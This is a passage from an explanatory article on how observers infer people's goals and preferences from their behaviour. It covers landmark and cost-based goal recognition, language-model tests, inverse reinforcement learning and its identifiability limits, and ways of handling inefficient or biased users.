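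Where the condition holds, the observer doesn't need to track anyone. It can calculate in advance which destination is most likely from each point on the map, then look up the answer when it sees someone there. It can also calculate a distance from each destination within which that destination is the most likely. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, two destinations are 9 units apart, one 8 units from the entrance and the other 11. The nearer one is the most likely destination for anyone within 3 units of it, and the further one for anyone within 6 units of it.

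The researchers compared the formulas on 774 problems, using maps from the computer game *StarCraft* and layouts of connected rooms. On the room layouts, the original formula took an average of about one to more than three minutes per problem, Δ₁ took three to seven seconds, and Δ₂ took about three seconds. Δ₁ gave exactly the same probabilities as the original formula, and the exceptional case never arose. But these maps usually offer many equally short routes between two points. Masters and Sardina say the exceptional case is routine in transport networks, and an office with a few corridors is more like a transport network than an open field.

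### Landmarks

In planning research, a landmark is a step that every plan for a goal must contain. To print and fetch a document, the worker has to send it, enter the printer room and take the pages. Making coffee may have four such steps, from entering the kitchen to picking up the full cup. In 2017, Ramon Fraga Pereira, Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi developed a way to recognise goals by counting landmarks. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, give the score as:

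score(G, O) = number of the goal's landmarks observed / number of the goal's landmarks

If the assistant has seen the worker send the document, the printer scores ⅓ and the kitchen 0. The method selects the goal with the highest score, and some versions also keep any goal within a set margin of it. Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but a program can find many of them quickly. It needs to do so only once per problem, and then it only has to count the landmarks reached.

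Meneguzzi and Pereira point out that this method doesn't assume the user is efficient. It therefore ignores the evidence that the cost difference measures. The worker could reach the printer by a longer route, so taking the left-hand corridor isn't a landmark for that goal, and her choice of corridor leaves every score unchanged. A score of ⅓ means that the assistant has seen a third of the necessary steps. It isn't a probability, so the assistant can't tell from it how much to risk on a guess.

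### Language models without training

Cost and landmark methods use only the formal model they are given, while a language model can also use general knowledge about how people stack blocks or deliver parcels. Gusmão and colleagues tested whether four language models could recognise goals "zero-shot", meaning without worked examples or training for the task.

Each prompt described the available actions, the objects, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions in order. The model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to one, then name the highest-scoring goal or goals and explain its reasoning. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those named. The 1,879 problems involved stacking blocks, student activities on a campus, deliveries by truck, and robots moving containers at a dock. The researchers compared the language models with the landmark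 method.

| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions seen | Correct with 50% | Correct with 100% | Average number of goals named with 10% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 0.1 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, appears to beat the landmark method when evidence is scarce, but it named almost five goals per problem, more than an assistant can usually prepare for at once. Gusmão and colleagues also calculated precision, which divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals named. With a tenth of the actions seen, the landmark method's precision was 39.4%, compared with 27.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B led only when given the whole plan, by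 94.2% to 89.1%.

GPT-4o was no more accurate when given the whole plan than when given a tenth of it. The researchers conclude that it relies on general knowledge about which goals are likely and fails to use new evidence. Its explanations often contradicted its scores. One explanation was that none of the goals included a certain block, when several did. GPT-4o tended to favour whichever goal came first in the list.

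Another possible explanation is that the prompt made models give their scores before writing out any reasoning. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order so that the written reasoning couldn't sway the scores, and they leave open whether the reverse order would help. GPT-OSS-20B generated between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, generated about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how much each model worked through the problem before answering.

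The prompt also didn't mention that the list of actions could have gaps. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes mistook a half-finished tower for the final one. Qwen 3.5-9B sometimes declared the sequence impossible and refused to continue, and for many problems it returned nothing. A person given the same instructions might also have assumed that the list was complete. The test therefore measures how these models handle this prompt, and a clearer prompt might bring better results.

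### Test sets made by a single planner

All these scores also depend on where the observed actions come from. Meneguzzi and Pereira noted in 2021 that most researchers used variations of Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 test problems, which derive from planning competitions and don't necessarily resemble real recognition tasks. Researchers create these problems by having a planner generate a plan for the true goal and then deleting some of its actions. A recogniser may do well because it suits the kind of plan this planner tends to produce.

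In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026), Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues tested the landmark method on several plans for the same goal. They used the SymK planner to generate five plans for each of the 2009 problems, then randomly removed actions from each plan. In one block-stacking problem with half the actions removed, the landmark method found the true goal for only one of the five plans.

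The table shows the share of the method's selected goals that were correct. The columns differ in how many of the five versions the method had to solve before the researchers counted the goal as recognised.

| Share of the actions seen | At least one version | At least three versions | All five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
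| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

With few actions visible, success depends on which plan the user follows. Abdelwahed and colleagues also report a gentler fall in accuracy, from 89% to 76% across the top row. Their accuracy figure counts each wrong goal the method rejects as a correct answer, so a recogniser that picks a single wrong goal from 20 candidates still scores 90%. The figure therefore isn't comparable with the percentages in the language-model test.

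The evidence that the old test set overstated the landmark method's accuracy is less convincing. Requiring five correct answers instead of one lowers any recogniser's score. A method that solved each version 80% of the time, independently of the others, would solve all five 33% of the time. In the new results, accuracy ranges from 76% to 89% with a tenth of the actions seen and from 91% to 98% with half, depending on how many versions the method must solve. Abdelwahed and colleagues point to accuracies of 85% and 95% on the old set, which fall within those ranges.

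SymK also generated all five plans for each goal, so the new set contains different plans from only one planner. The researchers suggest using a more diverse set of planners next. The language-model test also used an existing collection of planner-made problems, so nobody yet knows whether GPT-OSS-20B would do better than the landmark method when a user reaches the same goal in an unfamiliar way.

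## What behaviour cannot reveal even with unlimited data

An observer could watch a user for ever, record everything she did, and still not know what she wants. More varied test data and better planning programs would help every method described so far, but they would not remove this limit. It matters most when the observer must do more than pick the right goal from a list. For example, the assistant may know that the worker wants both her pages and a coffee, but not which she would give up if she only had time for one.

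To find that out, the observer needs her reward function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much she values it. A candidate goal such as "printer" is a simple special case, with a reward of 1 for reaching the printer and 0 for everything else. A full reward function can also include how much she enjoys the coffee and dislikes a noisy corridor.

### From choices back to values

In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum put forward inverse planning as an account of how people understand one another's actions. On this account, someone who sees a colleague set off down a corridor assumes that she plans sensibly, then asks which goals would make that route a sensible one. The usual link between what a user values and what she does is the Boltzmann rule:

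P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here *s* is the user's situation, *a* is an action and β is the rationality parameter. Q(s, a) is the value of the action, which is its immediate reward plus the rewards she can expect afterwards if she chooses as well as possible. Later rewards count for less. If her discount rate γ is 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. Ramírez and Geffner's formula applies the same rule to the costs of whole plans.

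Suppose the printer is worth 2 to the worker, the kitchen is worth 1, both are one step away and β is 1. She will choose the printer 73% of the time. An observer that has seen enough of her choices can infer from the 73% that the two values differ by 1, but only if it knows β. If β were ½, the same 73% would mean that they differ by 2.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out a similar problem for machine learning in 2000, under the name inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns how to act. Ng and Russell wanted to recover the rewards from the actions, and they assumed a user who always acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their main theorem. A reward function fits the user's behaviour exactly when, in every situation, the action she takes is worth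 at least as much as each alternative:

Q(s, action taken) ≥ Q(s, a) for every *s* and *a*

These conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards, so they usually leave a whole region of reward functions that fit.

Not knowing the user's true reward function may not matter if the observer only wants to copy her. An imitator can use any reward function that helps it imitate, but an observer that wants to know her preferences needs the true one (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). An observer also needs the true one to predict what she will do when her surroundings change (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

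More data won't shrink the region to a point. Cao and colleagues show that if the user keeps returning to every situation, the observed frequency of each action there converges to its true probability. The rest of the problem therefore starts with an observer that already knows her policy, the probability that she takes each action in each situation.

### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

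If a user values every outcome equally, whatever she does is optimal, so a constant reward fits the behaviour of any optimal user. Under the Boltzmann rule, a user with a constant reward would choose evenly between her options, so a constant reward doesn't fit the worker who picks the printer 73% of the time.

Amin and Singh also show that multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change optimal behaviour. They regard this as a harmless choice of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars.

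Shaping is harder to dismiss. Shaping a reward function means assigning any number Φ(s) to each situation *s*, then adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the discount factor. The amount added on entering a situation is, after discounting for the delay, the same as the amount subtracted on leaving it.

Suppose the worker can walk straight to the kitchen or go through the printer room, which has a second door into the kitchen. Setting Φ to −20 for the printer room and 0 elsewhere, with γ at 0.9, turns the first reward function in the table into the second.

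| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Desk to printer room | 2 | −16 |
| Printer room to kitchen | 1 | 21 |
| Desk straight to kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Value of going through the printer room | 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 | −16 + 0.9 × 21 = 2.9 |

Under the first function, she likes having her pages and she likes coffee. Under the second, she hates the printer room but greatly values coffee if she gets to it that way. Both functions make the longer route worth 2.9 and the direct one worth 1, so with β at 1 she takes the longer route 87% of the time. Nobody could tell the two functions apart by watching her in this office.

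Cao and colleagues work out how much of the reward function remains undetermined when the policy is fully known, using a close relative of the Boltzmann rule. For any policy that gives every action some chance, and any choice of one number per situation, exactly one reward function produces that policy and makes those numbers the values of being in each situation. With 100 situations and four possible actions in each, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to one, so 100 remain free.

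As long as nothing changes, an observer can safely use any reward function that fits the policy of a user who really does follow the Boltzmann rule. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that every such function ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one. An optimal user reveals less, since her behaviour shows which policies are best but not how she would rank the others. The Boltzmann user's occasional mistakes help the observer because the frequency of each mistake shows how much she minds it.

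Now suppose someone locks the door between the printer room and the kitchen, so that a trip to the printer room ends there. Under the first reward function, that trip is worth 2 and the kitchen is worth 1, so the assistant should help her fetch her pages. Under the second, the same trip is worth −16, so the assistant should send her for coffee instead.

### Watching the user in several environments

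Locking the door also lets the observer see which way the worker goes now, which is new evidence. Amin and Singh have a similar example with a maze. The user always takes a shortest path to a square called x, and some of those paths pass through another square, y. Only x may be rewarding, or y may be too, but less so. When the experimenter moves the walls, the user's new route shows that y is rewarding. Another layout shows that she prefers y if reaching x takes at least 11 steps and reaching y takes at most four.

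An observer that could redesign the environment at will could measure almost everything about a user's preferences. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the observer first finds the user's best and worst outcomes by giving her direct choices. It then has her choose between each remaining outcome and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until she switches. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. Amin and Singh accept that real observers don't have this power, and also study an observer that can only add and remove walls. They tested this more limited observer on a simulated 10 by 10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single layout, the largest error in even their best estimates averaged more than 5.

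Cao and colleagues prove that watching the same user in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, can determine her rewards up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to several users and gives an easy test of whether a group of users is varied enough. But the users must share one reward function, and coworkers often want different things.

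If the observer assumes that the user acts optimally, even unlimited experiments can't rule out one alternative, a constant reward, because anything she does in any environment is optimal under it. Amin and Singh exclude this case by definition, requiring the observer to be right only about users whose rewards aren't constant.

### When the observer doesn't know how the user decides

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the user turns her values into actions. But people make mistakes, many of them systematic. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore treats the way she decides as a second unknown. It describes a user by a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is her reward function and *p* is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The paper calls *p* a planner. It represents the user's decision-making,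 including her biases, and is separate from the observer's planning program. A pair fits if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the policy the observer has seen.

Their first theorem is that every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy π. The planner can ignore the reward function and always return π.

Suppose the worker always goes to the printer. At least three kinds of user would do that:

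| Planner | Reward function | Explanation of her behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, *p* | *R* | She wants her pages and goes to get them |
| Anti-rational, −*p* | −*R* | She wants to avoid her pages and always does the opposite of what would achieve this |
| Indifferent, always returns π | 0 | She wants nothing and simply goes to the printer |

Armstrong and Mindermann define −*p* as the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p*(−R) = *p*(R) = π, so the pair (−*p*, −R) fits the behaviour whenever (*p*, R) does. For a single choice under the Boltzmann rule, this means reversing the signs of β and every value, which leaves their products, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged.

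Watching in more environments can't distinguish the rational worker who wants her pages from the anti-rational worker who wants to avoid them. They will still behave identically if someone locks a door or moves the printer. Asking a question may not tell them apart either, since the worker's answer is also behaviour.

This kind of ignorance can make an assistant perform badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about the gap between what the assistant achieves and the best it could have achieved. For any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes this gap at least half as large as the largest gap possible for any policy and any reward function.

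### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the true pair

The anti-rational worker is a far-fetched explanation, and preferring simple explanations seems a natural way to rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

A program that specifies the simplest pair that fits can output π if we add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. Another short instruction turns π into the indifferent planner, and the program then adds a reward of zero. The program for the indifferent pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair. The same reasoning applies to a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the user does and 0 for anything else.

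A program needs only two extra minus signs to turn the true pair of planner and reward function into its opposite. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to prefer the user's real reward function to one that reverses everything she wants.

What counts as "slightly" depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the true pair could be the shortest program. The proofs apply to languages that can express those few instructions briefly, a requirement Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable.

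They also don't prove that the true pair is more complex than the indifferent one, but they argue for it as a conjecture. A realistic planner has to include people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair has to separate such effects from what people really want, while the indifferent pair only has to reproduce what they do. The conjecture is plausible, but the result about the two minus signs is more troubling for an assistant and doesn't depend on it.

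The theorem leaves it possible to know what another person wants, but only by using something besides that person's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations.

### When the model of the user is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that an observer can assume the user follows the Boltzmann rule even when this is only nearly true. If the user takes every action sometimes and her best actions most often, the observer will learn a reward function with the right best policies, whatever the exact pattern of her mistakes. Assuming that the user is optimal does not give the observer this tolerance for error. Under the Boltzmann assumption, a wrong β also leaves the ranking of the other policies unchanged, because with unlimited data it only changes the units of reward. β mattered in the corridor scene because the assistant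 had seen only one choice and had to decide how much to conclude from it.

A mistake about the discount rate is more dangerous. In the office with the unlocked door, a worker with a rate of 0.9 behaves the same way under both reward functions. If the observer thinks her rate is 0.8, the route through the printer room is worth 2.8 under the first function but only 0.8 under the second, which is less than the direct route. The two functions now favour different routes, and the observer cannot tell from her behaviour which function is hers.

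Skalse and Abate's later analysis shows that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct result, although they presumed in the 2022 paper that it would lead to one. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. At about 0.5, the rankings are almost unrelated. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the learned reward function about that far from the true one. So can any error in the observer's model of what actions do, such as a wrong estimate of how often the lift is out of order.

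These are worst cases. If the observer thought the rate was 0.89, the order of the routes would not change until the second reward function had a penalty of about 168 for entering the printer room and a reward of about 190 for the coffee beyond it, and few people have values like that. Skalse and Abate say that the results may be less severe if the observer considers only a restricted set of reward functions that includes the true one. Some errors also cancel. If the assistant uses the same wrong rate to learn her rewards and to plan for her in the same office, it will still send her the way she usually goes.

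Another of their results is that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. Suppose that, with β at 1, the worker values the printer 0.001 more than the kitchen. She will choose the printer 50.025% of the time. If the observer's estimate of that rate is a twentieth of a percentage point too low, the observer will conclude that she prefers the kitchen. But she hardly cares which she gets, so in this case the mistake would do her very little harm.

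Hong and Bhatia (2022) report a more hopeful result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that someone could construct small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors. But they also identify conditions under which the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model of the user, so better models reliably give better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions is opaque, and that another, a single best-fitting reward function, fails in most real cases. The ambiguity in the table is one such failure.

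Real users may also depart substantially from the model. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated user could see only a few steps ahead, and an observer that applied the Boltzmann rule to her inferred her values poorly.

### Adding assumptions about people

Stuart Russell has questioned whether the impossibility theorem matters in practice. When Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, he argues, it would have been ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose and had won by mistake. Armstrong agrees about that game, but says he has tried to lose to his own young daughter and failed because she didn't spot the move he had left open for her. A weak move can come from a player who wants to win or one who wants to lose, and an observer has to know the circumstances of the game to tell which.

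Armstrong and Mindermann call what an observer has to add "normative assumptions". These assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, assuming that people usually move towards what they value rules out the anti-rational worker. People must already share many such assumptions, because they constantly judge one another's motives and often agree.

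People don't always agree, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer therefore has to decide whose assumptions to use, and the user's behaviour alone can't show whether that decision was right.

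A program could instead learn from data how people decide. According to Skalse and Abate's overview of the field, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the model of the user and her rewards in separate steps, and met significant practical difficulties.

Armstrong has since argued that large language models have learned people's normative assumptions from human-written text. He gave GPT-3 (2020) two versions of a story in which Kasparov makes a weak move. In one, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000, and GPT-3's answer was that he definitely wanted to win. In the other, he was playing his young daughter and trying to encourage her, and the answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

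This is a good reply in principle because the model supplies information that isn't in the behaviour, but the evidence for it is thin. Armstrong tried only a few prompts, and the second story mentioned that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter. He points out that the model works on descriptions, so its words still have to correspond to the right things in the world. Even if a model can predict what people usually want, it must still weigh this against what a particular user does, and GPT-4o failed to do this in Gusmão and colleagues' test.

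### When the immediate goal is enough

An assistant that only has to predict where the worker is going can ignore most of these problems. Every pair that fits her policy leads to the same predictions as long as the office doesn't change, so the assistant doesn't need to know which pair is true.

Limiting the observer to single goals also removes some of the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate note that if only one move between situations carries a reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are best, so an error in it may do no harm. A list of single goals would also exclude the second reward function in the table, which includes rewards of −16 and 21.

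But such a list already contains normative assumptions. A designer who includes "printer" and leaves out "anywhere but the printer" has assumed that the worker is trying to reach the places she walks to. That assumption is nearly always safe, but assumptions about how she chooses between routes are riskier. The assistant in the corridor scene compared routes by counting paces. If the worker goes left because she likes the view, however, her choice is much weaker evidence that she wants the printer.

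Correctly predicting what a person will do may not be enough to help them. Suppose two workers go out to smoke at eleven every morning, one because she enjoys it and the other despite having resolved to stop. An assistant could predict both trips perfectly and call the lift in time for each, but only the first worker would want that help.

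## When inference from observed actions goes wrong

Any method of inferring goals from behaviour makes assumptions about the user, her surroundings and what the observer can see. Masters and Vered, in *What's the Context?* (2021), identified 20 such assumptions in research on recognising goals with a model of the world instead of a plan library. Researchers often leave these assumptions unstated, and when they do, they usually adopt the simplest version. They assume that nothing changes unless the user changes it, that her actions have predictable effects, and that she has one goal throughout. They also assume that she shares the observer's model of the world, tries to act efficiently, and doesn't behave differently because someone is watching.

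Few people meet all these conditions for long. When they don't, the observer may only stay unsure for longer than necessary, but it does more harm if it becomes confident of the wrong goal and acts on it.

### Inefficient users

How inefficient a user's actions are depends on their goal, so an observer that is still trying to infer the goal can't measure the inefficiency directly. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) gives the example of a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes and filling a pan with water wastes effort if she wants eggs but not if she wants potatoes. Heating the oven wastes effort whichever dish she wants. Masters and Sardina therefore call one sequence of actions less rational than another only if it wastes more effort for every candidate goal.

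An observer should become less sure of a user's goal when the user wastes effort on a detour. Ramírez and Geffner's formula scores each goal by its cost difference Δ. Masters and Sardina show that when a detour, however small, adds the same amount to the cost of every goal, this formula instead makes the leading goal more probable.

In the corridor scene, going left adds four units to the worker's trip to the exit and nothing to her trip to the kitchen. With β at 1, that makes the kitchen 28 times as likely as the exit. Suppose she then paces up and down for four units while she finishes a phone call. Both cost differences rise by four, and the kitchen becomes 54 times as likely. The pacing shouldn't have changed this ratio, because it added the same amount to both trips.

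The cause is the 1 in the likelihood, 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)). It limits the score of a goal with a small Δ but has little effect when Δ is large. A detour that raises every Δ therefore removes a limit that held back the leading goal but barely affected its rivals.

The effect can be modest. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, a walker on the shortest path to a goal starts going round in circles. With β at 0.1, the goal's probability rises from 0.42 when she first reaches the spot to 0.47 on her second visit and 0.48 on her tenth. *Expecting the unexpected*, their 2021 journal article on the problem, concedes that such results may become noticeable only when the user is highly irrational.

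A more practical problem with erratic users is that the most probable goal keeps changing. When another walker zigzags across the grid, the formula with β at 1 gives one goal a probability of 0.98, then a few steps later gives a different goal more than 0.99. An assistant set to act once a goal's probability reached 0.95 would have acted on both.

### The rationality measure

Masters and Sardina's remedy starts with a number that shows how efficient the user's actions look on the most favourable interpretation:

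RM = the largest value, over all candidate goals, of c(G) / c(G, O)

As before, c(G) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that achieves the goal, and c(G, O) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that achieves it and includes the observed actions. A rationality measure of 1 means there is at least one goal for which all the user's actions so far are efficient. A measure of ½ means that, whichever goal she has, she will have used at least twice the necessary effort by the time she reaches it.

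They then replace the original formula with this one, shown here for equal priors:

P(G | O) ∝ exp(−βΔ), where β = RM^γ

With the 1 removed, a detour that raises every Δ equally no longer strengthens the leading goal. β also now falls as the user becomes more erratic, which moves the probabilities closer together. The designer chooses γ, which controls how quickly this happens. Masters and Sardina set γ to 2 in their examples.

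Suppose the worker walks to the far end of the left-hand corridor, then back past her desk to the far end of the right-hand corridor, and then repeats the route. Each corridor is four units long. When she first reaches the end of the right-hand corridor, her whole trip will be at least 20 units long if she wants the printer, 23 if she wants the kitchen and 22 if she wants the exit. Direct trips would have been 10, 15 and 14 units long. The kitchen gives the highest ratio of direct trip to whole trip, 15/23 or 0.65, and squaring it gives a β of 0.43.

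| Where she is | RM | New β | Original formula, β = 1 (printer / kitchen / exit) | Repaired formula (printer / kitchen / exit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of left-hand corridor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 / 0.36 / 0.01 | 0.88 / 0.12 / 0.00 |
| End of right-hand corridor | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.06 / 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.18 / 0.41 / 0.41 |
| Left again | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.01 | 0.42 / 0.42 / 0.16 |
| Right again | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 / 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.27 / 0.36 / 0.36 |

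With the original formula, the exit's probability would swing between 0.01 and 0.47 for as long as she kept walking back and forth. With the repaired one, the three goals gradually become equally likely, which is a sensible response to this behavior.

(The printer's fall from 0.63 to 0.50 under the original formula is an exception to the proof, which takes for granted that the cheapest plan without the observed actions always costs the same. Once she has doubled back, a direct walk down the left-hand corridor counts as such a plan, so the cost for the printer drops from 12 to 10.)

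The top row shows a drawback of the repair. With likelihoods of 0.88 and 0.50, going left favours the printer over the kitchen by less than two to one. The repaired formula gives a ratio of more than seven to one, because exp(−βΔ) is the odds of the observed actions, not their probability. An assistant could avoid this by keeping the original formula and only lowering its β with the rationality measure. The printer would then stay at 0.63 in the top row, and the other rows would almost match the repaired formula's.

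Masters and Sardina suggest reusing a user's rationality measure on later occasions, so that an assistant would take her tendency to wander into account from the start.

### How people interpret inefficient movement

People can sometimes tell where an inefficient movement is heading sooner than they can with an efficient one. In a 2018 experiment by Inbal Berkovitz and Avi Parush, 30 people watched a robot arm reach for one of two equally distant targets and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which. Each person saw 14 movements in random order, seven towards each target, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve. People generally answered fastest when the arm kept as far as possible from the other target. The path that did this was the straight line for one target but the most roundabout path for the other, so in the second case people identified the target sooner from the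 least efficient movement than from the most efficient one.

Treger and Kaminka, in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022), simulated the 14 movements to test whether cost-based formulas were slow to identify the target in the same movements as people were. Three formulas, including Ramírez and Geffner's, all converged on the right target at the same point in each movement. Those points accounted for 39% of the variation in people's response times across all the movements, but only 9% across the movements towards one of the targets.

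Treger and Kaminka then added a library of known paths. Their program gives a path a score of 1 if the observed movement matches it. Otherwise, the program works out a movement that takes the arm to the nearest point on the path and continues efficiently from there. The path's score is then the cost of the best direct movement divided by the cost of this one. Each target gets the score of its best path. When paths to different targets overlap, both targets score well and the program doesn't clearly favor either. People also hesitated in these cases. This version accounted for 69% of the variation.

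Treger and Kaminka conclude that people first match a movement to a plan they know and fall back on efficiency when nothing matches. The evidence is indirect. They gave the program all 14 paths in advance, and they admit that any method using a library of known plans would probably have done as well. The participants started without such a library, and Treger and Kaminka can only conjecture that they built one up during the experiment.

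In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger found that people also quickly learn someone's peculiar way of moving and discount it when inferring that person's goal. In a second experiment, people described the movements in their own words. Whether they explained an unnecessary movement by a goal depended on how efficient it was for that individual, not on how efficient the path was in itself. For example, people look for a reason when a colleague who normally walks straight weaves along the corridor, but not when she always walks that way.

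Accounting for a specific habit preserves more evidence than lowering β does. Suppose the worker always walks to the window before going anywhere else. An assistant that lowers β for her gives less weight to everything she does, including her choice of corridor. An assistant that has learned this habit can ignore the window visit and still give her choice of corridor full weight.

### Learning a user's habits from examples

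*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) presents a recogniser that learns habits from records of earlier behaviour. In its example, a person can reach the grocery shop by walking east then north, or north then east through a park. Both routes take the same time, but she always walks through the park. Her workplace is to the south-east. When she sets off east, an observer that assumes only that she takes efficient routes can't tell whether she is going to the shop or to work, but one that knows her habit can infer that she is going to work.

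GRAIL needs a set of recorded journeys for each candidate goal. From each set, it learns a policy that imitates how the user pursues that goal. Given part of a new journey, it compares each action with the one each policy would have taken, averages the squared differences for each policy, and picks the goal with the smallest average. This step needs no planner, so it can run quickly.

The researchers tried three ways of learning the policies. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded action in each situation. GAIL trains a policy to act so much like the user that a second program can't tell their behaviour apart. AIRL does the same but also learns a reward function. The researchers compared these with GRAQL, which learns by trial and error how best to reach each goal and so assumes efficient behaviour.

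The researchers first gave the user a preference between equally short routes in a simulated grid with two goals, as in the park example. All three versions of GRAIL identified every goal after seeing 20% to 40% of the journey, while GRAQL did no better than guessing. They then made the user turn left and right on the spot before every action. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a recogniser's answers are right with what share of the true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

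| User's behaviour | Goals | Journey seen | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Needless turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Needless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Shortest path | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

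Imitation helps most when the user is inefficient and there are many goals. When there are only two goals and the observer has seen little of the journey, assuming the user is efficient works better, even for the user who makes needless turns. Cloning also does worse than GRAQL whenever the user takes the shortest path.

These results show how well GRAIL recognises habits it was trained on. For each goal in the grid, the researchers generated ten journeys in the same way, then trained GRAIL on seven and tested it on three. The results don't cover a new employee with no recorded journeys, or a familiar one who starts avoiding the park in winter. Elhadad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simulated behaviour, with a fixed list of goals and surroundings that never changed.

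### False beliefs and temptation

A habit may take the worker to the shop by an odd route, but a false belief or a moment of weakness can take her somewhere she didn't want to be. The observer may then conclude that she wanted to be there. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café, not knowing that it has already closed. An observer that assumes she knew will infer that she wanted something else, such as a walk.

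Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, let the observer account for such mistakes. They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures the person's impatience. This makes nearby rewards disproportionately attractive.

Suppose *k* is 1, and a woman values lunch at a vegetarian café at 9 and a doughnut at 5. The café is five steps away, and the route passes a doughnut shop after three steps. When she sets out, the café is worth 9/6 = 1.5 to her and the doughnut 5/4 = 1.25, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 5 and the café, now two steps away, is worth only 9/3 = 3, so she goes in and has a doughnut.

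Evans and colleagues call her naive if she doesn't foresee that she will give in. A sophisticated person with the same tastes knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer that assumes people act efficiently misreads both of them, because it can explain the naive person's change of course and the sophisticated person's longer route only as random mistakes.

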